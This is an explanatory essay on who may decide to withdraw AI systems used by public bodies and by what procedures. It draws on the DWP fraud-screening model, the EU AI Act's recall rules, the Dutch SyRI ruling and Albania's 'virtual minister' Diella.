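# Withdrawing an AI System from Public Service: Who May Decide and by What Procedure

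## What a public body delegates to an AI system, and how delegated authority is taken back

A person or body that holds a power delegates it by giving someone else the task of exercising it. Representative government depends on delegation. Voters cannot write tax law or decide benefit claims themselves, so they elect people to do it, and those people pass parts of the work to ministers, agencies and officials. Political scientists call the party that delegates the "principal" and the party that acts the "agent". Public bodies now in turn give parts of the work to AI systems. Withdrawal occurs when a collective takes back authority it had delegated, whatever procedure it uses.

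In Britain, for example, new claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. Since 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning tool to screen those requests for fraud. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official description from December 2025, calls the tool a "supervised binary classifier", a program that learns from past cases to label each new request as high-risk or not. An employee looks at the evidence for each high-risk request and approves or declines it. In 2024–25 the department paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion.

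### The chain from voter to system

*Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm, Müller and Bergman, 2003) compares 17 West European countries and divides parliamentary government into four steps of delegation: from voters to representatives, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants. Civil servants extend the last step when they delegate work to an AI system.

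In the benefit case, voters elect members of Parliament, and Parliament decides that the benefit exists and, in broad terms, who qualifies. Ministers decide how hard to pursue fraud and how much trouble honest claimants should bear as a result. Officials settle matters that look technical, such as which past outcomes the classifier learns from and how high a score must be before a claim goes to a human. The classifier estimates the probability of fraud and, according to the legal magazine Counsel, flags claims above the threshold. A caseworker decides whether to pay.

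To guard against bias in the review, DWP mixes high-risk referrals with a control group, withholds the risk score, and does not tell the caseworker that a model produced the referral. The caseworker therefore has no way to stop relying on the model. That decision rests with the head of the Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service, whom the department lists as the tool's senior responsible owner, and with that official's superiors.

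*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) argues that in arrangements like this, human review at the end of a process deals with effects, because designers and managers have already fixed the objectives, the data and the trade-offs. Santoro worries most about systems that run continuously and set their own intermediate goals, such as a city platform that shifts police patrols towards districts with more recorded incidents and so generates more records there. The Advances Model is much simpler, but its most consequential choices still come before any caseworker opens a file.

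DWP lists no outside supplier for the model. Where there is one, the chain of delegation also branches to a company that is bound by contract but that voters cannot directly control. Santoro regards procurement as the moment when public authority formally passes into system design. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat both developers and deployers as agents of the public, to varying degrees, and warn that both may use secrecy to serve their own interests.

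In the older chain of delegation, everyone who held authority could be named. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, argue that responsibility disappears when AI systems carry out sequences of decisions on welfare or immigration, because designers, buyers, deployers and overseers can each blame another. Control can also lie with a different tier of government from the one that runs the service. Scotland and Wales run their own health services, for example, but the UK Parliament controls the data protection and medical device rules for AI in them. Anyone drafting a withdrawal procedure must therefore first establish whose authority the system is exercising.

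In an earlier article of the same title, Strøm (2000) judged parliamentary government better suited to dealing with "adverse selection", the danger of choosing a bad agent, than with "moral hazard", the danger that an agent behaves badly once in place. Testing an AI system before purchase addresses the first danger, while a power of withdrawal is needed for problems that arise later. These problems can occur without anyone's bad intent. Engin and colleagues point out that changes in how an agency collects its data can degrade a model's performance unnoticed.

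### Four things a public body could withdraw

People who call for an end to "the algorithm" may mean the model, the product, the use or the programme. The model is the trained core that turns inputs into outputs. The product is the model together with the software, settings and support that make it usable. The use is deploying the product for one purpose in one service, and the programme is the public activity which that use serves. If a city runs a housing-advice chatbot, for example, the model may be a general-purpose language model that thousands of other customers also use, the product a vendor's chatbot, the use its place on the housing department's website, and the programme the advice itself, which staff could give by telephone.

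In the DWP case, the model is the classifier, and the product is the classifier plus its connection to the claims system and the routing of referrals. The use is screening advance requests, and the programme is controlling fraud in advances. If the department ended the use, it could rely on its other fraud controls or return to its earlier practice of requiring every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before payment.

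So far DWP has chosen to change the model and keep everything else. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the department found the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, although caseworkers rejected referred requests from both groups at equivalent rates. Claimants aged 35 and over were also more likely to be referred, and their referrals were less likely to be correct. DWP conceded that the model was not working as well as it expected and promised to retrain it.

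In 2020, after a public outcry, the British government abandoned an algorithm for awarding A-levels, the school-leaving qualifications, and reverted to teachers' assessments. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) cites the case as a failed attempt to delegate the state's educational authority. The grading programme continued without the algorithm, and students still received grades.

Keeping the four apart also matters for evidence, because a programme's results do not by themselves show whether a particular use of a model is justified. DWP estimates that its model identifies fraud risk about three times as effectively as random selection, and that annual fraud and error on advances has fallen to between £0 and £60 million. That fall is mostly a result of the programme as a whole. According to Trendall, the department's most senior official told Parliament that the model had directly saved less than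 £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refused requests, and that improvements in controls overall had prevented considerably more.

### Whether the system holds any authority

For the purposes of withdrawal, authority is a right to make decisions that others must accept, granted by someone entitled to give it. A tool lets its user do more or work faster, but doesn't give them that right. The Advances Model is a tool by this definition, because it is the caseworker's decision that has legal effect. A claimant can appeal against that decision in the standard way, and DWP provides no separate appeal against the model.

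The model still has effects that no caseworker chose. Claimants it refers and a caseworker then approves wait a median of one day longer than those the department approves automatically.

Some writers on algorithmic government describe its power in stronger terms. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, refers to "AI authorities" that increasingly regulate people's lives, and asks what would make them legitimate. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, describe the allocation of welfare by algorithm as an act of rule. These descriptions capture what it is like to be subject to such systems, but they do not show that a system has a right to rule. Mei and Broyde's own first principle is that public power must be lawfully delegated through the participation of the governed.

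Engin and colleagues make the fullest case for the opposing view, that an AI system holds no authority of its own. They argue that authorisation is a relationship between human beings, and they leave open whether people judge better than machines. Engineers can make a system answerable by logging its outputs and auditing its performance, but accountability also requires a person or institution that bears responsibility and that others can sanction, remove or overrule. Having one AI system review another adds another check but still leaves no one responsible. Giving an AI system the title of minister, as Albania did in 2025, does not create the human relationship that authorisation requires.

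Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines an AI called Landru that designs better policies than politicians do and follows public wishes more closely. The citizens vote to defer to it on everything. Slater thinks this society still loses some of its autonomy, just as an employer who lets an assistant make all the important decisions is not wronged but has not made those decisions. In Slater's view, a community has to authorise important decisions itself, perhaps by a vote, and understand them well enough to do so. If that is right, a standing power to dismiss Landru would not be enough to make its rule legitimate. The objection has considerable force against a system that sets policy, but little against a fraud screen that leaves the decision to a human.

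Ordinarily, withdrawing an AI system means ending an official's or agency's permission to rely on it for some purpose. The official's own authority continues unless someone removes that too.

AI company leaders argued over a much larger handover in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI systems far more intelligent than people. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Meta's Alexandr Wang rejected a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said people should have agency over the future. As Castro (2026) recounts in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei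 called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Axios, which had published the report, stood by it. Amodei distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. That distinction is hard to apply to public-sector systems, because a task such as scoring a benefit request is also part of governing.

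### Locke on trust and forfeiture

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) is the classic statement that entrusted power can return to those who gave it. Locke treats a legislature as a trustee that people set up to preserve their "property", and this purpose limits the power they give it. Legislators who betray the trust forfeit that power, which returns to the people to place where they think best. Locke says "the people shall be judge" of whether a betrayal has happened, because whoever appoints a deputy must keep the power to discard him.

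Locke expected the objection that governments would be unstable if the people could declare their power forfeit. He replied that people tolerate great mistakes and many bad laws, and resist only after a long train of abuses. Forfeiture is therefore a remedy for tyranny and far too drastic for a faulty classifier. Locke adds that the people cannot exercise their supreme power until the government has dissolved.

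The same work sets a less demanding rule for subordinate officers, who have only the authority explicitly granted to them and all answer to some other power in the state. A legislature that has put the execution of its laws into other hands may take it back "when they find cause". Withdrawing a benefit-screening system is much more like this than like a revolution.

A delegation can be invalid from the start. Locke argues that a legislature may not delegate its lawmaking power at all, because the people gave it authority "only to make laws, and not to make legislators". American administrative law allows a legislature to delegate to an agency but requires it to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) offers this rule as a lesson for delegation to AI. The rule also helps when a public body wants to withdraw a system, because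 nobody can show that the system has failed at its purpose if that purpose was never written down.

Judging how delegated authority is used also requires information. In the benefit case, DWP itself assesses whether the model should continue in operation, so the department judges its own use of delegated power. Parliament does receive some information. In September 2026 its Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, published DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), on the model's effectiveness. But the department withheld detail from 17 fields of its public record, saying that disclosure could help fraudsters. Cofone and Strandburg accept that such fears are sometimes justified and sometimes an excuse for self-interest. They propose starting with error rates across groups, which an agency can publish without helping anyone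 cheat, and demanding further disclosure where the pattern looks wrong.

Legislatures already delegate to central banks and regulators, and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) attributes the success of such delegation to the principal's ability to monitor the agent, assess it and revoke its powers. An AI system that understood its principals far better than they understood it would undermine the monitoring that revocation depends on. A binary classifier is easier to monitor because the obstacle is secrecy, which a legislature can order an agency to lift.

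### Four procedures, and two meanings of "recall"

Constitutions and statutes set out procedures for using the general right to take power back. Four are well established for human office-holders and public bodies, though their details vary from place to place.

| Procedure | Who starts it | Who decides | Grounds | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall election | Voters, usually by petition | Voters | Often any reason; some places require a stated cause | The office-holder serves out the term |
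| Impeachment | An accusing body, often a lower house | A separate body, often an upper house or a court | Stated charges of wrongdoing | The office-holder stays |
| Vote of no confidence | Members of a representative body, by motion | The same body | Loss of support; no need to prove wrongdoing | The executive stays |
| Sunset clause | A date fixed in advance | The body with power to renew | Whatever that body thinks relevant | The authority ends |

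The last column matters most for AI systems, which can run for years without anyone deciding that they should. Of the procedures in the table, only a sunset clause ends the authority when nobody acts.

Locke's *Second Treatise* anticipates parts of this list. It allows the people to grant power for a limited time, after which the power reverts to them, and lets a legislature replace a subordinate executive "at pleasure" or punish it for maladministration. It offers no such basis for a recall election, because a recall lets voters remove an office-holder while the government remains in place.

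The word "recall" has one meaning in elections and another in the law of goods. A recall election is a popular vote on whether to remove an office-holder before their term ends. A product recall is an order or decision to return, disable or take out of use something already supplied, typically because it is unsafe, though the legal definition varies. An AI system in public service could face either. Residents might vote to end its use in their city while the supplier continued to sell it elsewhere, or a regulator might order it out of use throughout its jurisdiction without consulting residents. A petition to "recall" a city's AI system should therefore specify whether the signers want a vote or an order to the supplier.

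## Who can switch off a public AI system under present law

Recall elections, impeachment, votes of no confidence and sunset clauses were developed for people and institutions. The decision to stop an AI system in public service currently falls instead, in most cases, to the body that deployed it, a government above that body, a market regulator, a court or the supplier. Their powers differ in scope. For example, a housing department can end its own use of a chatbot, but only the supplier, or someone with power over the supplier, can withdraw the underlying model from every customer.

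### The deploying body

The body that deploys the system has the widest power to switch it off and needs the least justification. Unless a statute or court order obliges it to use the system, it can stop for any lawful reason, including cost or a change of policy, without showing that the system did harm. Switching off may take minutes, but replacing the system's work and ending the contract take longer. Stopping use does not by itself end the duty to pay. Within the organisation, whoever approved the deployment can decide to end it, as can that person's superiors. An elected council can force a withdrawal by voting to end the contract.

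Rules in the European Union and the United States turn the power to switch off a system into a duty in some circumstances. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 calls the supplier of a system its "provider" and the organisation using it the "deployer". Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in welfare, policing and border control. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires deployers to monitor these systems. If a deployer has reason to think a system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator without undue delay. This duty applies without proof of harm or an order to stop. A public authority must also refuse to use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's public database.

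This duty's weakness is that the deployer judges its own evidence. The Act does not bind DWP, but if an EU agency found a disparity between nationalities like DWP's in a high-risk tool, it would have to ask whether the disparity threatened a fundamental right. If it had reason to think so, it would have to suspend the tool before repairing it. Article 26 sets no test for switching a suspended system back on.

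In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set a comparable rule in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must follow minimum practices for these systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to comply and requires them to stop using any system that does not meet these practices.

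An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, on the ground that following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The same officer is responsible for promoting AI within the agency. OMB can press an agency to comply, but the memorandum is an instruction from one part of the executive to another. A person harmed by a system can appeal the decision, but an appeal does not give them the power to make the agency switch the system off.

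### A higher level of government

A legislature can forbid a use by statute, and a minister or governor can usually direct the agencies that answer to them. Neither has to prove the system is faulty. Their power over a city or region depends on the constitution and on who provides the funding.

Texas shows that withdrawing state funding may not shut down a public AI system. Percival (2026), in *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras*, reports that Governor Greg Abbott moved in August 2026 to direct state agencies to stop funding Flock Safety cameras, which use AI to read licence plates and record passing vehicles. Abbott also halted new installations along state roads. Neither step automatically removed the cameras that cities already had, and League City, a suburb of Houston, was still running its 55 when residents voted on them in November.

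A national government can instead act on the supplier. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the technology companies may provide to foreign countries and nationals. The models were available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats this and related federal actions as a licensing system in practice.

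Officially, the federal framework for such models is voluntary. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment*, Executive Order 14409 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before releasing them to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. That procedure applies before release, but the Commerce Department acted against models that were already available. A public body that had built a service on one of them could have lost access to the model for almost three weeks, for reasons unrelated to how the service treated its users.

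### A market regulator

EU law regulates AI systems largely as products, and gives the power to remove them to "market surveillance authorities", the national regulators that check whether products comply with the rules. *Article 3* of the AI Act, as presented on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a "recall" as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use once deployers have it. It defines a "withdrawal" as any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market.

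A withdrawal order in this sense therefore doesn't affect a system that a city is already using. To take that system out of use, the regulator must order a recall. The Act's "withdrawal" is much narrower than the word's general sense, so "market withdrawal" is a safer name for it in any document that uses both senses.

*Article 79*, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the procedure:

1. The regulator must have sufficient reason to consider that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It then evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If it finds a risk to fundamental rights, it must bring in the public bodies that protect those rights.
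2. If the system does not comply, the regulator requires the "operator", a term that covers deployers as well as providers, to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The regulator sets the deadline, which can be no longer than 15 working days and is shorter if other EU product law says so.
3. If the operator fails to take adequate action in time, the regulator itself must restrict or prohibit the system, withdraw it from the national market or recall it. It notifies the European Commission and the other member states.
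4. If none of them objects within three months, EU law treats the measure as justified. The period is 30 days where the system breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions.

The 15 working days run only from the regulator's order. Article 79 sets no deadline for the evaluation before that order, and the evaluation is likely to take the longest for a complex system. A finding against a system does not necessarily end its use, because correction is one of the permitted outcomes. Under *Article 82* (European Commission edition), a regulator can also require measures against a high-risk system that complies with every rule but still presents a risk.

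The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive power over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The exceptions in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, include critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and systems that police or border authorities provide. The AI Office has authority over a deployer only if the deployer is the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group.

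A city with a housing-advice chatbot could therefore face two regulators. If a small vendor built the chatbot on another company's model, the national authority would supervise both the vendor and the city. If the model's developer sold the chatbot directly, the AI Office would supervise the developer, and the national authority would still supervise the city. The national authority could ask the AI Office to act against the developer, and the Office would have up to four months to say whether it will act.

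The AI Office has the same removal powers as a national regulator, including recall, but must notify the national authority before it uses them. It must also give the company its preliminary findings before it formally decides that the company has broken the rules. If the company offers commitments, the Office can make them binding and close the case, so an investigation may end with the system still running. To enforce its orders, the Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

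### Which EU duties apply now

The Omnibus postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national regulators were not ready, but it left the regulator's procedure and the right to complain in place. As of December 2026, the law is as follows.

| Rule | Date from which it applies |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025, with two further prohibitions from 2 December 2026 |
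| Regulator's power to order correction, market withdrawal or recall (Article 79) | 2 August 2026 |
| Right to complain to a regulator (Article 85) | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems listed by use, such as welfare and policing (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
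| Final date for compliance by high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 |

The duty of deployers to suspend a risky system and the ban on using unregistered systems are not yet in force. A public body can suspend a system now, but Article 26 does not yet require it to.

The postponement also weakens the regulator. Under Article 79, the regulator can order the removal of a system that breaks the Act, but most of the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. For a welfare or policing system already in use, the main ground for removal today is that it involves a prohibited practice. Chatbots and systems that generate content must also meet transparency rules, which took effect in August 2026.

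Older systems have even longer to comply. The high-risk rules will cover a system that was in service before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A system counts as older if the first unit of its type and model went on the market before the relevant date. A benefits agency that buys a screening tool in 2028 could therefore have until August 2030, provided that the supplier lawfully sold an identical one in 2027. The grace period ends if the supplier then significantly redesigns the tool. For a machine-learning system, the deadline may depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change of design.

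### What a complaint can and cannot force

Any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to the regulator, even if they are not a citizen, a voter or a user of the service. Under *Article 85*, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, the regulator must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures. The article does not require the regulator to open an evaluation or decide by a given date, and the system keeps running in the meantime.

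The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* describes a separate channel that the AI Office runs for complaints about the systems it supervises. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, complainants must identify themselves and give contact details. Only people with a professional connection to the companies concerned can complain anonymously, so a benefit claimant who fears being marked as a troublemaker cannot. Complaints about other systems go to national authorities.

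The AI Office may use its powers after a complaint, but it does not have to. It must take the "utmost account" of a request from a national regulator and answer within four months, so a complainant may do better to persuade the national regulator to take up the case. A complainant can also turn to equality bodies and other public institutions that enforce fundamental rights. The Omnibus entitles these bodies to obtain documents about a system through the market regulator when their work requires it, which an ordinary complainant cannot do.

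*EU AI Act Decoded*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the Act gives people fewer rights than other EU laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, a complainant can sue a data protection authority that ignores a complaint or gives no update within three months. The AI Act has no equivalent. *Recital 170*, in the European Commission's edition, explains that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people whose rights AI systems harm, and that the Act's right to complain does not replace them. In practice, using those remedies often means going to court.

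### A court

A court can stop an AI system only when someone with the right to sue brings a case, and only on legal grounds. It cannot stop a system merely because the system is unpopular or a poor use of money. A court may issue an urgent interim order within days, but a full ruling can take years.

The best-known example is the case against SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication), a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. SyRI combined records from several public bodies, such as those on work, tax, housing, benefits and debts, and flagged people for possible investigation. In 2018 a coalition of civil society groups, including the Dutch lawyers' committee for human rights (NJCM) and the campaign group Privacy First, sued the Dutch state. Two well-known writers joined them as claimants, and the trade union federation FNV joined later.

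On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into people's lives, largely because the system was too opaque to check. The state had disclosed neither the risk model nor the indicators it used, a kind of secrecy that DWP also defends.

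The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect because they conflicted with higher law. That removed the system's legal basis nationwide, including for people who had taken no part in the case. The government did not appeal. Control of welfare fraud continued by other means, and the ruling did not prevent Parliament from passing a new law with better safeguards.

A court can also restrict a system without removing it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) recounts that the court could not verify the tool's method, a trade secret, but still allowed judges to use it. The court required written warnings about the tool's limitations and ruled that a score must not determine a sentence. Opacity was a problem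 in both cases, but the Dutch claimants challenged the legislation that authorised a whole system, while Loomis challenged only his own sentence. Anyone who wants a court to end a system, not just correct one decision, needs to challenge the authority to use it.

### The supplier

A supplier can unintentionally end a public service by retiring the AI model behind it. Many public bodies use models over the internet that run on the supplier's computers. Suppliers regularly retire old models because keeping them available ties up hardware and staff. After the retirement date, requests to the old model fail, and a chatbot that depends on it stops answering unless someone has connected it to another model. The supplier needs no public reason to retire a model. The notice it gives depends on its policy and contracts. Anthropic, for example, has promised customers at least 60 days' notice before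 it retires a publicly released model.

Sixty days is a short time for a public body that has to test a replacement, consult the public and perhaps run a new procurement. The body may not receive the notice at all. If a city buys its chatbot from a vendor that rents the model from a developer, the developer will normally notify the vendor.

The vendor may then switch models without telling the city. Residents see the same chatbot, but the earlier tests were run on a different model. For anyone trying to keep control of delegated authority, this is at least as serious as the service stopping, because people will notice if it stops.

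A public body can reduce its dependence on a supplier through a contract that requires direct notice of a model's retirement, a minimum period of continued service, and the body's approval before any replacement goes live. Without such terms, it usually has no legal means of making the supplier keep a model available. It can also choose a model whose trained parameters it can hold and run on its own computers, so that the supplier cannot end the service by retiring the model. A small authority may not be able to afford the hardware, security and maintenance this requires.

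Under *Article 20* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act will also have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately, and inform deployers where applicable. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes and tell the regulator. These duties follow the postponed timetable, so for welfare and policing systems they begin in December 2027. They concern faults in the system, so they will not give a city any say when a provider retires a system for commercial reasons.

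### Whether affected people can withdraw a system

People subject to a public AI system can usually complain or sue, but they seldom have a right to withdraw it. In the EU, they can complain, but a regulator decides whether to withdraw the system. Under the US federal government's minimum practices, they can appeal a decision, but the agency decides whether to keep the system.

Rost's study rates separately whether outside institutions can correct or halt an AI system and whether the people it affects can effectively contest its decisions. For sentencing tools in American state courts, Rost rates institutions' ability to correct or halt them "adequate", since several jurisdictions have restricted or withdrawn such tools, but rates defendants' ability to contest decisions "strained". Defendants cannot inspect the algorithm or contest its inputs, and their only institutional channel is an ordinary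 appeal. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, as Rost acknowledges, but they provide some independent evidence that the law lets institutions, but not defendants, remove these tools.

The SyRI case is the strongest evidence on the other side, because people outside government started it and it ended a national system within two years. But the claimants had to show that the legislation was unlawful, and the judges decided whether it was. The coalition would have had no case against a lawful but unpopular system, however many people it represented.

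Article 22 of the GDPR gives individuals something closer to a right of refusal. It entitles them, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision made solely by a machine if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A decision that a caseworker genuinely reviews usually falls outside this rule, so the rule would offer little protection against a screening tool like DWP's. Even where Article 22 applies, one person's refusal does not stop the system from being used on everyone else.

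A local vote can come closer to a collective right. But League City's vote was formally advisory, and the residents' "no" had force because the council had agreed beforehand to act on it.

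## Whether to remove the system or the official who answers for it

League City's residents voted directly on the cameras. Elsewhere, people angry about a decision involving AI have tried to remove the officials who made it. Anyone drafting a withdrawal procedure has to decide whether it should cover removing the system, the official, or both.

### What each choice changes

Withdrawing a system protects people from its future effects, but it does not reverse past decisions or compensate anyone. The official who approved the system also stays in post and may buy a similar one. If DWP stopped using the Advances Model, for example, the model would no longer refer claimants unevenly by nationality, but the same managers would choose its replacement.

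Removing an official ends that person's authority over everything they ran, including work unrelated to AI. The system keeps running until someone else stops it. The main benefit is that other officials learn they can lose their jobs for choosing a system badly. However, an official who expects to be dismissed over an uneven error rate has a reason not to measure it.

Voters also cannot remove every official. The senior responsible owner of the Advances Model is a civil servant, whom only superiors can dismiss. The nearest people voters can remove are members of Parliament, who are several steps away from whoever set the threshold for referring a claim.

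A public body can remove both the system and the official, but it should decide the two questions separately. A supplier's update can ruin a system that an official chose carefully, and an official can break procurement rules to buy a system that works well. Investigators will need the system's logs, settings and earlier versions to judge the official, so an order to switch off the system should require the deploying body to keep them.

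### Albania's virtual minister

Albania blurred the choice by giving Diella, an AI system, the title of minister. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the portal, developed Diella, and according to Courthouse News' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025), Microsoft helped.

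On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of the new cabinet. He said Diella would decide all public tenders and make them "100 per cent corruption-free", the newspaper Dawn reported.

The legal basis was two decrees by President Bajram Begaj, one on 12 September appointing Rama and another on 15 September appointing the cabinet. According to JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026), the disputed clauses made the prime minister responsible for setting up and operating the virtual minister.

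Diella addressed parliament by video on 18 September, appearing as a woman in traditional dress. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* recounts that Rama had to give it some of his own speaking time because the decree made Diella one of his responsibilities. Opposition lawmakers banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Fortune (2025) reported that the opposition then boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament.

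There is little sign that Diella has ever decided a tender. In February 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described it as still technically a chatbot. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert whom Shehu interviewed, knew of no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026) reported that by August the government had promised that Diella's decisions would be auditable but had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders.

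Prosecutors in that investigation accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks. As of August 2026, they had charged the agency's director and deputy director but had not indicted anyone. The suspect tenders do not include Diella's development. Ending Diella would therefore not address the alleged corruption, and the system could continue under new agency leaders.

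A separate lawsuit is narrower still, challenging only the use of an actor's likeness for Diella. Anila Bisha agreed in December 2024 to let the e-Albania chatbot use her face and voice for a year, and says nobody told her that it would become a minister. She has asked a court to suspend the use of her likeness and award her €1 million. The government denies misusing it. If Bisha wins, Diella may need a new face, but the software can stay the same.

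### The Constitutional Court's decision

Thirty-nine lawmakers from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike the Diella clauses from both decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister responsibilities that neither the constitution nor any statute provides for. They also alleged breaches of the separation of powers and of the rules for appointing ministers. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up ...* reports that the opposition also objected more broadly to giving public tasks to a mechanism that cannot take responsibility for its choices.

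The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. In its announcement, which Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints in full, the court noted that it had never ruled on AI before. It stated that using AI cannot change the constitutional and legal order under which public bodies exercise their powers and answer for them, and that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace those powers. The court derived this from the rule of law and the principle of legality.

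The opposition could have used that principle, but the court found that it had no jurisdiction to apply it to the decrees. The court considered three of its powers under Article 131 of the constitution.

| What the court may review | Why the challenge failed |
|---|---|
| Whether general rules made by public bodies comply with the constitution | The clauses affect one person, the prime minister, and do not in themselves create new powers or structures |
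| Disputes over powers between branches of the state | The lawmakers were not a party to such a dispute and it did not directly harm them |
| The eligibility, election and conflicting roles of constitutional office-holders | Diella is not an office-holder |

The lawmakers' lack of standing therefore defeated only one of the three grounds. JavaNews reports that the court accepted there might be a dispute over powers, but held that a fifth of parliament could not bring it without identifying a constitutional power of its own that the decrees infringed. The powers the lawmakers cited belonged to the prime minister, the cabinet and parliament as a whole. Rama is prime minister and leads the cabinet, and his party has a majority in parliament, so those with a better claim to sue had little political reason to do so.

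The court published its full reasoning on 9 November. The passages quoted in Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) describe the virtual minister, Diella, as an AI program with no legal capacity, no ability to act independently and no rights of its own, so the rules on who may become a minister, and what other posts a minister may hold, do not apply to it. Nor is Diella a ministry, because it has no organisation, assets or legal responsibility of its own. The court regarded it as a tool for processing data in public procurement. According to the headline of Aleksi's (2026) report for the public broadcaster RTSH, *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja*, creating the platform is within the prime minister's powers and the platform exercises no public functions.

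Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They would have struck down the clauses as unconstitutional.

The majority ruled that Albania has no AI minister in law, whatever the decrees call the system. It did not rule that Albania may have one. The ruling protects the public in one respect, because Rama cannot pass a minister's legal responsibility to a program. But it also leaves the title in place with no legal test of whether the president should have used it.

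The court's decision may matter more if Rama keeps his promise about tenders. Under the court's principle, putting Diella to use would not give it the power to award a contract. An official with that power would have to make or adopt the award, and a losing bidder could challenge the official's decision. The court did not have to settle that point because it treated Diella as a tool for handling data.

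### Removal procedures reach only people

The Special Court against Corruption and Organised Crime suspended Belinda Balluku, the deputy prime minister and energy minister in the same government as Diella. The government challenged the suspension, but the Constitutional Court left it in force in February 2026, and observers expected parliament to lift her immunity next, according to Tirana Times' *Deputy Prime Minister Resuspended By Court Ruling* (2026). Diella, by contrast, has no office from which a court could suspend it and no immunity to lift, and it cannot be charged or resign.

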